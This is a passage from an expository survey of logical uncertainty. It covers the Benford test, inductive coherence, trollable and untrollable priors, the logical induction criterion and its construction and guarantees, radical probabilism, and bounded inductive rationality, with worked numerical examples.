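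$$c\,k\,\frac{\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

of $p$, for some constant $c$. Tosses of a biased coin would satisfy this condition with probability one. To pass the general test, a program's probabilities must converge to $p$ on every irreducible pattern. The first digits of the huge numbers probably form such a pattern, but that is a conjecture.

The algorithm that passes looks for a class of similar sentences. To assess the $N$-th sentence of the language, it considers every short program $X$ that accepts the sentence within a time limit $T(N)$. The sentences that $X$ accepts are a candidate class. It also considers every short program $Y$ that accepts the sentence, in case truths are more or less common in that part of the class. For each pair, it counts how many sentences that both programs accept it can already settle by searching for proofs. If it has settled the first $Q$ of them and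 a fraction $F$ are true, it gives each candidate probability $P$ a penalty:

$$\max\left(K(X),\ \frac{|F-P|\,\sqrt{Q}}{K(Y)\,\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the length of a program in digits. For each $Y$, the algorithm uses the $X$ that gives the lowest penalty. It then rates $P$ by the worst result over all $Y$ and returns the $P$ with the best rating.

Suppose $X$ has 20 digits, $Y$ has five digits and accepts the whole class, and 30% of the settled sentences are true. After 100,000 sentences, the second term for $P = 0.5$ is only about 8, so 0.3 and 0.5 both have a penalty of 20. After ten million sentences, the penalty for 0.5 is about 76, while the penalty for 0.3 is still 20.

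The proof that the algorithm passes uses the program $Z$ that recognizes the irreducible pattern. When the class $X$ is $Z$, the penalty for the correct probability stays below a fixed constant, whatever $Y$ is. When the test $Y$ is $Z$, the penalty for any wrong probability eventually exceeds that constant, whatever $X$ is. The algorithm's output therefore approaches the correct probability.

The running time is at most on the order of $T(N)\,N^4 \log T(N)$. $N$ is the sentence's position in a list of all sentences, so it grows exponentially with the sentence's length. With 20 symbols, there are about ten trillion strings of length ten. For the ten-trillionth sentence on the list, the bound exceeds $10^{65}$ steps even with the shortest time limit that the theorem allows. In a conference version of the paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that the running time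 is impractical, and say the algorithm is meant to show that the property is achievable.

The algorithm is also not designed to be coherent. We can give it more time on a sentence by putting pairs of negations in front, which moves the sentence down the list without changing its meaning. As we add more pairs, the answers converge to one if the sentence is provable and to zero if it is refutable. Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether the answers converge for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

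### What inductive coherence adds

The Benford test is about frequencies. A reasoner should also respect logical relationships between sentences it cannot yet prove. For example, a slow program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, turned this into a definition. At stage $n$, a program gives every sentence an estimate, and it is inductively coherent if it satisfies three conditions:

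1. Its estimate for a contradiction converges to zero.
2. If each sentence in a list provably implies the next, its estimate at stage $n$ for the $n$-th sentence converges.
3. Given three lists such that, for every $n$, the theory (PA, for example) proves that exactly one of the three $n$-th sentences is true, its estimates at stage $n$ for those three sentences add up to one in the limit.

Conditions 2 and 3 apply to any list that a program can write out in polynomial time, even if the proofs grow much faster. Suppose one list contains theorems and the other two repeat "0 = 1". The theory proves that exactly one of the three $n$-th sentences is true, so their estimates must add up to one in the limit. The estimates for "0 = 1" go to zero, so the estimate at stage $n$ for the $n$-th theorem goes to one. For large $n$, the program therefore gives the $n$-th theorem an estimate near one at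 about the time the list reaches it, perhaps long before the program could find a proof. A list may also repeat one sentence forever, so every inductively coherent program is coherent in the limit.

To build such a program, Garrabrant and colleagues modified Demski's prior to draw random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with the lists already kept. Suppose a 30-digit program prints an infinite list of theorems. The approximation draws $2^n$ programs at stage $n$, so by stage 33 it has a more than 99.9% chance of having drawn this one. Since the list contains only theorems, it can conflict only with inconsistent lists, which longer searches eventually remove. The estimates for all the theorems on the list then rise together, without a separate proof of each.

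At stage 10, the process draws 1,024 programs of 1,024 digits each, so calculating the probabilities directly means covering $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ combinations.

Inductive coherence also does not require a reasoner to give a distant digit of π a 10% chance of being a 7. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that the modified prior cannot learn such frequencies. Suppose the data are tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. A single wrong prediction eliminates a program, so after 1,000 tosses the surviving programs that predicted every toss have a combined weight of about $2^{-881}$. But a program can also skip the first 1,000 tosses and predict only the next one. Specifying where to begin takes perhaps 20 extra bits, so such programs have a weight of around $2^{-20}$. These untested programs dominate the forecast. The argument is incomplete, because it doesn't cover programs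 that predict some of the earlier tosses.

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported in 2016 that the institute's researchers could get a program to respect logical relationships or to learn frequencies, but had found it difficult to get one program to do both. The logical induction criterion achieved both later that year.

### How true theorems can mislead

An agent could also start with a computable prior over sentences and update it by Bayes' rule whenever it learns a new theorem. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* presents a theorem by Demski and Scott Garrabrant that someone can push such an agent's belief in an undecided sentence up or down at will, only by choosing which true theorems to reveal.

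Suppose the agent's probabilities $P$ are computable, respect propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), and give every theorem of PA a positive probability. Let $A$ be a sentence with a probability strictly between zero and one. The adversary needs a theorem $B$ of PA with $P(B \mid A) \le 1/2$.

Some theorem $B$ must have $P(B \mid A)$ of at most 1/2. Suppose instead that $P(B \mid A)$ were greater than 1/2 for every theorem $B$. If PA refutes a sentence $C$, then "not $C$" is a theorem, so $P(C \mid A)$ would be less than 1/2. A program could then calculate $P(S \mid A)$ for any sentence $S$ and answer "yes" if it was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes, which would solve the consistent guessing problem. No program can do that. (If a program can only approximate $P$, the same argument gives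 a theorem with $P(B \mid A)$ of at most 0.51, which works almost as well.) The adversary can find $B$ by going through PA's theorems and calculating $P(B \mid A)$ for each.

The adversary now reveals "$A$ implies $B$", which is a theorem because $B$ is. It rules out the case in which $A$ is true and $B$ is false, but no case in which $A$ is false. The new odds in favour of $A$ are therefore

$$\frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(\text{not } A)} = P(B \mid A) \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

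This is at most half of the old odds. Suppose the agent starts with $P(A) = 0.5$ and $P(B \mid A) = 0.5$. The case "$A$ and $B$" has a probability of 0.25, "$A$ and not $B$" has 0.25, and "not $A$" has 0.5. Revealing "$A$ implies $B$" removes the second case, so the probability of $A$ falls to 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. The updated probabilities are still computable, so the adversary can find another suitable theorem and do the same again:

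| Theorems revealed | Odds for $A$ | Probability of $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 to 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |

The adversary can raise the probability again by finding theorems that the agent considers unlikely if $A$ is false, and revealing that "not $A$" implies them. Twenty such theorems would take the odds from 1 to 1,024 to 1,024 to 1. As long as $A$ remains undecided and its probability has not reached zero or one, the adversary can keep raising and lowering it, so the agent's beliefs may never converge.

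The post compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this absurd may lose some confidence in the axiom.

The adversary misleads the agent by withholding $B$ itself. Suppose the agent also gives $B$ a probability of 0.5 if $A$ is false. If it learned $B$ after the first step, only "$A$ and $B$" and "not $A$ and $B$" would remain, each with an original probability of 0.25, and the probability of $A$ would return to 0.5. The agent's own theorem prover could mislead it in the same way, without an adversary, by finding proofs in an unlucky order. Demski had proposed updating on the fact that a sentence is provable instead of on the sentence itself, but the post shows that this does not help.

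The theorem does not apply if the agent considers how it came to see each proof. One participant in a discussion at MIRI compared the problem to estimating the colours in a ball pit. An observer should draw different conclusions if a person chooses which balls to show than if the balls come out at random.

### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents Sam Eisenstat's solution, which treats the order of the proofs as part of the evidence. The process again draws random sentences, each with a fixed positive weight, and discards those that contradict the sentences kept so far. But it checks only for contradictions in propositional logic, which a program can always detect. The agent assumes that it sees theorems in the order in which this process draws them. When it sees a theorem $S$ after $n - 1$ others, it updates on the claim "the $n$-th sentence drawn is $S$", which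 is more specific than "$S$ is true".

This puts fixed limits on the agent's probability for any sentence $A$ that the revealed theorems do not yet settle. The next sentence drawn is $A$ with probability at least $A$'s weight, and the same holds for "not $A$". If $A$ has a weight of 0.01 and "not $A$" has a weight of 0.005, the probability of $A$ stays between 1% and 99.5%, whatever theorems the adversary reveals.

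We can see why the halving trick fails by considering only $A$, $B$ and their negations. Let $A$ and "not $A$" each have a weight of 0.01, so that $A$ starts at 50%, and let $B$ and "not $B$" have equal weights. After the agent sees "$A$ implies $B$", drawing "not $B$" would refute $A$. If $B$ and "not $B$" also have weights of 0.01, the probability of $A$ falls to 37.5%. But if their weights are 0.0001, it falls only to about 49.8%, because the process will probably draw $A$ or "not $A$" before "not $B$". The weights of all sentences add up to one, so the adversary soon runs out of sentences with enough weight to lower the probability of $A$ much further.

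The same fact explains why the agent's beliefs converge. Some finite set of sentences contains all but 0.0001 of the total weight. If $A$ has a weight of 0.01 and is still unsettled, the chance of drawing a sentence outside the set before $A$ is at most 0.0001/0.0101, or about 1%. There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to the sentences in the set, so the revealed theorems eventually stop ruling out more of these assignments. After that, a new theorem can affect $A$ only through sentences outside the set, so it changes $A$'s probability by at most about 1%, and a larger set makes this bound smaller.

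The limit of the agent's beliefs depends only on which theorems it eventually sees, not on their order. If it eventually sees every theorem of PA, this limit is coherent. At every finite stage the beliefs are computable, unlike those given by Demski's prior. If $A$ and "not $A$" have weights 0.01 and 0.005, the chance that the process has drawn neither after 305 draws is below 1%, so a program can calculate in advance how many draws it needs for a given accuracy.

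The limits protect only sentences with a substantial weight. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* notes that only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level. If a sentence's weight is one in a trillion, so is its lower limit, and an adversary may still be able to push its probability very low for a while. The agent also never learns how the adversary chooses theorems, so even after a long run of selected evidence, it expects later theorems to come from the original distribution.

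Eisenstat's prior is also poor at learning frequencies. A revealed theorem changes the probabilities of other sentences only by ruling out contradictions, so seeing a thousand digits of π barely moves the agent's probability that the next digit is 7 towards 10%.

Checking for contradictions in propositional logic can take exponential time and leaves the agent no room for uncertainty about complicated propositional formulas. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up by Appel, proposes replacing the fixed check with a changing pool of random programs. Each program accepts or rejects lists of sentences within a time limit, and the process removes any program that rejects the theorems seen so far. The agent could then learn which rules the theorems obey, including rules that are faster to check than full propositional consistency. But Appel found that a useful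 rule may eventually reject both a sentence and its negation. The process would then have to drop the rule, so the agent would expect a rule that had always held to fail at some point.

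## Logical induction

Unlike Eisenstat's prior and the program that passes the Benford test, logical induction both respects logical relationships and learns frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016. Its one starting requirement is that, if we treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is weaker than the requirement in the Dutch book argument, since a bookie who happens to know a digit of π can still win a single bet.

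### A market in sentences

The reasoner works day by day while a deductive process reveals theorems. This process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, $D_1, D_2, \dots$, each containing the one before. For example, $D_n$ might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

On day $n$, the reasoner gives each sentence $A$ a price $P_n(A)$, a rational number from 0 to 1 that a program can calculate. A share of $A$ pays one dollar if $A$ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. The reasoner has to buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at these prices.

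A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day $n$ is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day and returns the number of shares to buy or sell. The formula can use addition, multiplication, maximums and a form of division that never divides by zero. This makes the orders vary continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot switch from buying one share just below 50 cents to selling one at 50 cents. A trader is efficient if a program can write out its formula for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

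Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share of its negation 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes) 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, at a net cost of 2.47 dollars. Its holdings are worth 3 dollars if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 4 dollars if it is false, so the trader profits either way.

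Whether a trader exploits the market depends on the value of its holdings in every world that the revealed theorems leave open, not just the true one. A world makes each sentence true or false. It is consistent with $D_n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and respects "and", "or" and "not", even if it breaks laws of arithmetic that the process has not yet revealed. For example, until the process reveals that 1 + 1 = 2, the valuation of the trader above includes a world in which it loses 6.47 dollars.

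Let $T_i(A)$ be the number of shares of $A$ that the trader buys on day $i$, with sales counted as negative, and let $W(A)$ be 1 if $A$ is true in world $W$ and 0 otherwise. The trader's total profit in that world after day $n$ is

$$V_n(W) = \sum_{i \le n} \sum_{A} T_i(A)\,\bigl(W(A) - P_i(A)\bigr)$$

The trader exploits the prices if the values $V_n(W)$, over all days $n$ and all worlds $W$ consistent with $D_n$, are bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the prices. A computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor over the deductive process.

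For example, suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process reveals the theorem on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, its shares are worth a dollar each in every remaining world, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never decides. Suppose PA proves "$A$ or $B$" but neither $A$ nor $B$. A trader that buys ten shares of $A$ at 20 cents and ten of $B$ at 30 cents pays 5 dollars. Once the process reveals "$A$ or $B$", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world.

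### Constructing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can calculate such prices for any deductive process. The program simulates the traders and chooses each day's prices so that the traders make almost no profit.

The program first needs a list of all the efficient traders. No program can pick out exactly the programs that run in polynomial time, so this one lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$, it runs each listed program for at most the number of steps given by the paired polynomial at $n$. If a listed program does not produce a valid strategy in time, its trader makes no trades that day. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and no others.

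Next, the program caps the traders' losses. For each trader and each whole number $b$, it creates a copy and scales down the copy's orders so that it can never lose more than $b$ dollars in any world still consistent with the revealed theorems. Suppose a copy with a budget of 10 dollars is already down 7 dollars in some world, and today's order could lose another 6 dollars there. The copy has only 3 dollars left in that world, so the program halves the order. A copy that has used up its whole budget in some world stops trading.

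The program then combines all the copies into one trader. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$, and trader $k$ starts trading on day $k$, so only finitely many traders are active at once. There are infinitely many budgets, but above a certain size the cap makes no difference, so the program can add up those copies in one step. The combined trader can lose at most 2 dollars, because that is the sum of $b \times 2^{-k-b}$ over all $k$ and $b$. If any efficient trader exploited the prices, one of its copies would too. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit and lose at most 2 dollars on the others, so it would also exploit the prices.

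The last step is to find prices at which the combined trader makes almost nothing. Imagine adjusting every price by the rule

$$\text{new price} = \text{old price} + \text{shares the trader would buy at the old prices}$$

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, so does the result of this adjustment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under the rule. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. For example, if the trader orders $3(0.6 - p)$ shares of a sentence at price $p$, the fixed point is 60 cents, where it orders none. If it buys one share whatever the price, the fixed point is one dollar.

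The fixed point may involve irrational prices, but by continuity, nearby rational prices limit the trader's profit on day $n$ to at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. The program tries every list of rational prices until it finds one that meets this limit. It can check each list in finite time because only the truth values of the finitely many sentences traded that day affect the profit. Over all days, the combined trader makes at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. It therefore does not exploit the prices, and neither does any efficient trader.

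Every step finishes, so the prices are computable, but the method is far too slow to use in practice. If the combined trader deals in 100 sentences, there may be $2^{100}$ combinations of truth values to check for each list of prices. Even with prices in whole cents, there are more than $10^{200}$ possible lists. Garrabrant and colleagues give no overall running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the rational numbers.

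### Pricing the digits of π

The digits of π illustrate how the criterion forces a reasoner to learn frequencies. Suppose the reasoner always prices "the $n$-th digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents on day $n$. An efficient trader could profit by calculating the digit, which takes only polynomial time in $n$, so the price would have to approach 0 or 1, whichever was correct. For an example where the right answer is 10%, Garrabrant and colleagues use digits much further out, at positions given by the Ackermann function. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is already far too large to write down.

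Let $S_n$ be the sentence that the $n$-th of these digits is a 7, and suppose its price on day $n$ is always 20 cents. Assume also that the digits look random, meaning that 10% are 7s in every infinite selection an efficient program can make, even using the prices. This assumption about the digits is plausible but unproved.

A trader can sell one share of $S_n$ for 20 cents and wait until the deductive process settles the sentence. If the digit is a 7, the trader pays a dollar, for a net loss of 80 cents. Otherwise it keeps the 20 cents. After 1,000 settled sales it has received 200 dollars and paid out about 100, a profit of about 10 cents per sale.

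The trader must wait for each sale to settle before making another. If it sold a share every day, its unsettled sales would pile up, because later digits take ever longer to calculate. In the world where all the unsettled digits are 7s, its losses would have no limit. With only one sale open at a time, the open sale can lose at most 80 cents. An early run of 7s may add further losses, but these are limited because the proportion of 7s approaches 10%. The trader's possible losses are therefore bounded while its profits grow without limit, so it exploits the prices.

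The same method works against any price that stays too high or keeps returning to a level that is too high. The trader might sell nothing at 11 cents or less, a whole share at 12 cents or more, and a fraction in between so that its orders are continuous. It makes at least one cent per share on average, so it would exploit the prices if the price of $S_n$ on day $n$ reached 12 cents infinitely often. The same argument works for any price above 10 cents, and a similar trader can buy when the price is too low, so the price of $S_n$ on day $n$ must approach 10 cents. Later, when the process settles $S_n$, its price moves to 0 or 100 cents.

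The trader may have to wait an extremely long time between sales. The theorem allows this because it sets no limit on how long the price can take to improve.

### What else the criterion implies

Most of the other guarantees have similar proofs, in which a failure of good reasoning would give some trader a way to make money.

Prices converge because a trader could otherwise profit from their swings. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high price and repeat. An adversary therefore cannot push the reasoner's beliefs up and down forever, though it can do this to a computable Bayesian. The guarantee holds for every computable order of theorems, including one chosen by a program that reacts to earlier prices.

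The limiting prices are coherent. Suppose the prices of two incompatible sentences settle at 30 and 40 cents, but the price of their disjunction settles at 60. Once the process has revealed the incompatibility, a trader can buy the disjunction and sell the other two sentences every day. The payouts cancel in every world, and the trader keeps 10 cents each time. The same reasoning shows that the price of every theorem must approach one dollar. The limiting prices are therefore a prior over the completions of PA.

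A logical inductor also learns to assign high prices to theorems long before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. PA does have a proof for each particular input $n$, which can be found by running the program. If the price of "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" were below 95 cents on day $n$ infinitely often, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and repeat. The price on day $n$ must therefore approach one dollar, even if the proof for input $n$ arrives thousands of years later. The same is true of every list of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

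The reasoner may be unable to tell which of the three numbers the program will output, but its prices must still reflect the fact that exactly one of them will be the output. If the prices of "0", "1" and "2" were 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for 1.20 dollars and pay out exactly one dollar later. The day-$n$ prices of the three outputs for input $n$ must therefore add up to one dollar in the limit. Similarly, if exactly three of the seven sentences in each group are true, the prices within a group add up to three dollars in the limit. Logical induction therefore implies inductive coherence, and the example of the digits of π shows that it also learns frequencies.

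The calibration guarantee is conditional. Suppose the reasoner gives prices near 80% infinitely often, to sentences that the theory can settle. The proportion of these sentences that are true may never converge, but if it does, it converges to about 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list that starts with one sentence, followed by blocks of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether a distant digit of π, different for each block, is even. A price of 50% is right for each block in advance, yet after a block of a billion true sentences, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true. If an efficient program can learn how earlier sentences turned out before the next forecast is due, there is a stronger guarantee that the average difference between price and truth goes to zero.

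The reasoner also satisfies strict non-dogmatism. Suppose the theory never refutes $A$, but the price of $A$ falls towards zero. A trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on, without ever spending more than a dollar in total. Some consistent world always makes $A$ true, and the trader's profit in that world grows without limit. So the price of $A$ cannot approach zero and, by a similar argument with sales, the price of an unprovable sentence cannot approach one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of $A$ is at least $C \times 2^{-k}$, where $C$ is a fixed constant and $k$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $A$. They also show that an infinite list of axioms can keep a positive probability if a program can list them and they are consistent with the theory.

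This lets the reasoner learn from observations. Suppose the language contains new symbols $b_1, b_2, \dots$, about which the axioms say nothing, to represent a sequence of 0s and 1s. For every finite string $x$, the limiting prices satisfy

$$P_\infty(x) \ge C \times M(x)$$

where $M$ is Solomonoff's universal prior and $C$ is a positive constant. The total loss of $P_\infty$ on any sequence is therefore at most a constant number of bits greater than that of $M$. The reverse is false, because $P_\infty$ gives positive probability to the set of sequences that encode completions of PA and $M$ gives it zero. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some of the symbols could stand for the pixels in a webcam's images. The same reasoner could then learn about its surroundings and about mathematics.

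If we condition a logical inductor's prices on a sentence $A$ every day, the result is a logical inductor for the theory with $A$ added as an axiom. On a particular day, however, the reasoner can price "$A$ and $B$" higher than $A$. If $A$ is priced at 1 cent and "$A$ and $B$" at 12 cents, dividing the second price by the first gives $B$ a conditional probability of 1,200%, so the definition caps the result at 100%.

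A logical inductor can also have accurate beliefs about its own prices. Suppose an efficient program lists claims that the price of $S_n$ on day $n$ is above 5 cents. Eventually, true claims have prices near one dollar and false claims have prices near zero, except when the price of $S_n$ is very close to 5 cents. This exception matters for a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. If the price were 75 cents, the sentence would be true and buyers would make 25 cents. If it were 85 cents, the sentence would be false and sellers would make 85 cents. As $n$ grows, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that efficient traders cannot exploit the difference.

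The current price of a sentence also approaches the reasoner's estimate of its future price. If the reasoner learned that it would later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it would now give it at least about 95%. This self-trust avoids paradox because it uses a gradual threshold. With a sharp threshold, the reasoner could condition on the 80-cent sentence having a price of at least 80 cents, and it should then conclude that the sentence is false.

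### Which impossibility theorems it avoids

Each of the earlier impossibility theorems rules out some combination of properties, and logical induction gives up at least one property in each case:

| Impossibility theorem | What logical induction gives up |
|---|---|
| No program can compute a coherent probability on PA | The daily prices are computable but not exactly coherent, and their limit is coherent but not computable |
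| No program can approximate a coherent, non-dogmatic probability that becomes certain of every true general law | It does not become certain of every true general law |
| Every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence | It is guaranteed to do well only against efficient traders |
| Someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can keep moving a computable Bayesian's beliefs | It does not update on theorems by Bayes' rule |

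A reasoner that gives up certainty about general laws also gives up certainty that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, the limiting price of "no proof in PA ends in 0 = 1" is below one dollar, because the revealed theorems never rule out the models of PA in which an extra number encodes such a proof. But for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the price on day $n$ of "no proof in PA of at most $f(n)$ symbols ends in 0 = 1" approaches one dollar. The reasoner therefore expects every search for a contradiction to fail for as long as anyone could run it, which is enough for most practical purposes.

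Putnam's adversarial sequence appears here as a list of self-referential sentences, where the $n$th is true if and only if its price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. Their prices approach 50 cents, so the reasoner loses about one bit per sentence and never learns the pattern. A program that calculated each price first could predict the sentences perfectly. If the program ran in polynomial time, an efficient trader could copy it and exploit the prices, so no logical inductor's prices can be calculated in polynomial time.

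### Guarantees without deadlines

The logical induction criterion does not constrain what a reasoner believes on any particular day, including the day an agent has to act. This is a more basic weakness than logical induction's running time. We can take a logical inductor, set every price to zero on day 23, and still have a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the same is true for any change to the prices on finitely many days. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers raised this worry about limiting guarantees before the paper appeared.

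No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose one could calculate, for each sentence and each threshold of 99 cents, 99.9 cents, 99.99 cents and so on, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that threshold if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, checking whether the price is ever too low after one of the calculated days. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below one dollar, so the second search succeeds. No program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no program can calculate these waiting times. Mercier and colleagues' objection to limit-computable probabilities therefore applies to logical induction too.

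This matters for Levine's example of an agent that faces an unfamiliar program. FairBot is a program that plays a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. It reads the other player's source code and cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that the other player will cooperate. A version that can search only short proofs has no answer between yes and no when its search fails. A logical inductor could instead give "the other program will cooperate" a probability of, say, 90% while the search continues. But the theorems concern long lists of similar sentences, so they offer some reason to trust the estimate after many encounters with similar programs, not when an agent meets a single unfamiliar one.

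Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources badly. It cannot be directed towards a question that matters to a decision, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and it has no method for choosing which questions to work on. It finds patterns by going through every efficient method of detecting them, so it offers little insight into how a scientist invents a good theory. It may also give poor answers about what would follow if a theorem were false. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, a logical inductor might have had sensible beliefs about what would follow if it were false, but no theorem guarantees this. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues add that the algorithm's belief updates are not very transparent. We can prove that no efficient trader exploits a price, but it is hard to explain why the price moved when a particular theorem appeared.

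*Logical Induction* expresses the hope that simpler methods will work in practice. Designers could choose a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then use a standard approximation method to find nearly stable prices. Such a system might learn to respect logical patterns, but this was untested in 2016. The most useful idea for designers may be that each trader can contribute one small piece of logical knowledge without predicting anything itself. For example, if the prices of $A$ and "not $A$" add up to 80 cents, a trader can buy both and improve the prices without knowing what $A$ means.

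### Changing beliefs without Bayes' rule

A logical inductor changes its probabilities without conditioning on anything it has observed. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* connects this with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's much earlier argument that Bayes' rule is not the only rational way to change one's mind.

The standard argument for updating by Bayes' rule assumes that an observation makes some claim $X$ certain, and that it leaves all probabilities conditional on $X$ unchanged. Together these give

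$$P_{\text{new}}(Y) = P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{old}}(Y \mid X)$$

which is Bayes' rule. A further assumption, empiricism, is that beliefs may change only in response to observations. Radical probabilism rejects all three assumptions but still requires an agent's beliefs at any one time to obey the laws of probability.

In Jeffrey's best-known example, a person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Suppose a glance raises the probability that the cloth is green from 30% to 70%, without making any claim certain. If the person thinks the cloth has a 40% chance of selling when it is green and an 80% chance otherwise, the probability of a sale falls from 68% to 52%. The conditional probabilities of 40% and 80% stay the same, but a radical probabilist could also revise those by thinking harder about what customers like.

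This freedom does not make every change acceptable. If an agent prices a ticket at 50 cents today and is certain to price it at 70 cents tomorrow, a bookie who knows this can buy the ticket now and sell it back tomorrow for a sure profit. An agent should therefore expect tomorrow's probability to equal today's on average, as long as it trusts the process that will change it. It has no reason to trust beliefs it expects to form after a blow to the head, for example. Jeffrey did not try to handle logical uncertainty. Logical induction departs further from the standard view, because even the laws of probability hold only approximately for its daily prices. However, some of this self-trust can be proved for logical induction and does not have to be assumed.

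### From prices to choices

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer applied similar ideas to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers hypotheses, which are efficient programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward.

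The agent is rational in this sense if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it enough to reject it. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation and comparing the reward with the promise. It may reject the hypothesis only if the total shortfall over these tests grows without limit.

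Suppose the agent must choose each day between 15 cents and a ticket that pays one dollar if the next digit in a sequence of distant digits of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 50 cents. The tickets pay about 10 cents on average, so after 100 tests the shortfall is about 40 dollars, and the agent can eventually ignore the hypothesis. Another hypothesis recommends the 15 cents and promises 15 cents. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can never reject this hypothesis, and its own estimate must be at least 15 cents on all but finitely many days. Since the agent's estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, it must earn at least 15 cents a day in the long run. It does this without calculating any digits or assigning probabilities to them.

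An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis starts with some money and bids the reward it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis receives occasional allowances so that the agent never permanently stops testing it, but the allowances become small enough, on average, not to distort the agent's estimates. The auction requires no search for stable prices, so it avoids the slowest part of the logical induction algorithm.

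This approach lets an agent learn which decision methods work without needing a full set of beliefs about logic first. But the guarantee is again about long-run averages, and the agent has to test bad hypotheses to find out that they are bad. These limits are acceptable when each choice has low stakes, but not when a single mistake could do permanent damage.

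## Estimates judged by computational complexity

Eisenstat's prior and logical inductors start from the sentences of a formal language and the proofs that connect them. Another line of research starts from limited computing time and compares an estimate with what other fast programs could achieve on similar questions, which need not come from a formal theory.

### Knowing a fact and knowing a method

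In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson argues that complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, can partly explain why people are not logically omniscient. In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by calculating 40² − 3², but far fewer can quickly find the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so a theory that treats knowledge as a set of known facts cannot explain why one is easy to reach and the other is hard.

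Aaronson suggests that knowing something, such as Spanish, often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in reasonable time. A person may have a fast method for multiplying numbers but no fast method for factoring them.

An agent can combine the methods it knows in every possible way without becoming omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some easily computed functions, such as addition and multiplication, and some ways of building new functions from them, such as feeding one function's output into another. These rules generate exactly the functions that a program can compute in polynomial time. An agent that knew every method the rules generate would still be unable to compute most functions, including $x^y$, whose result for two 100-digit numbers would be far too long to write down.

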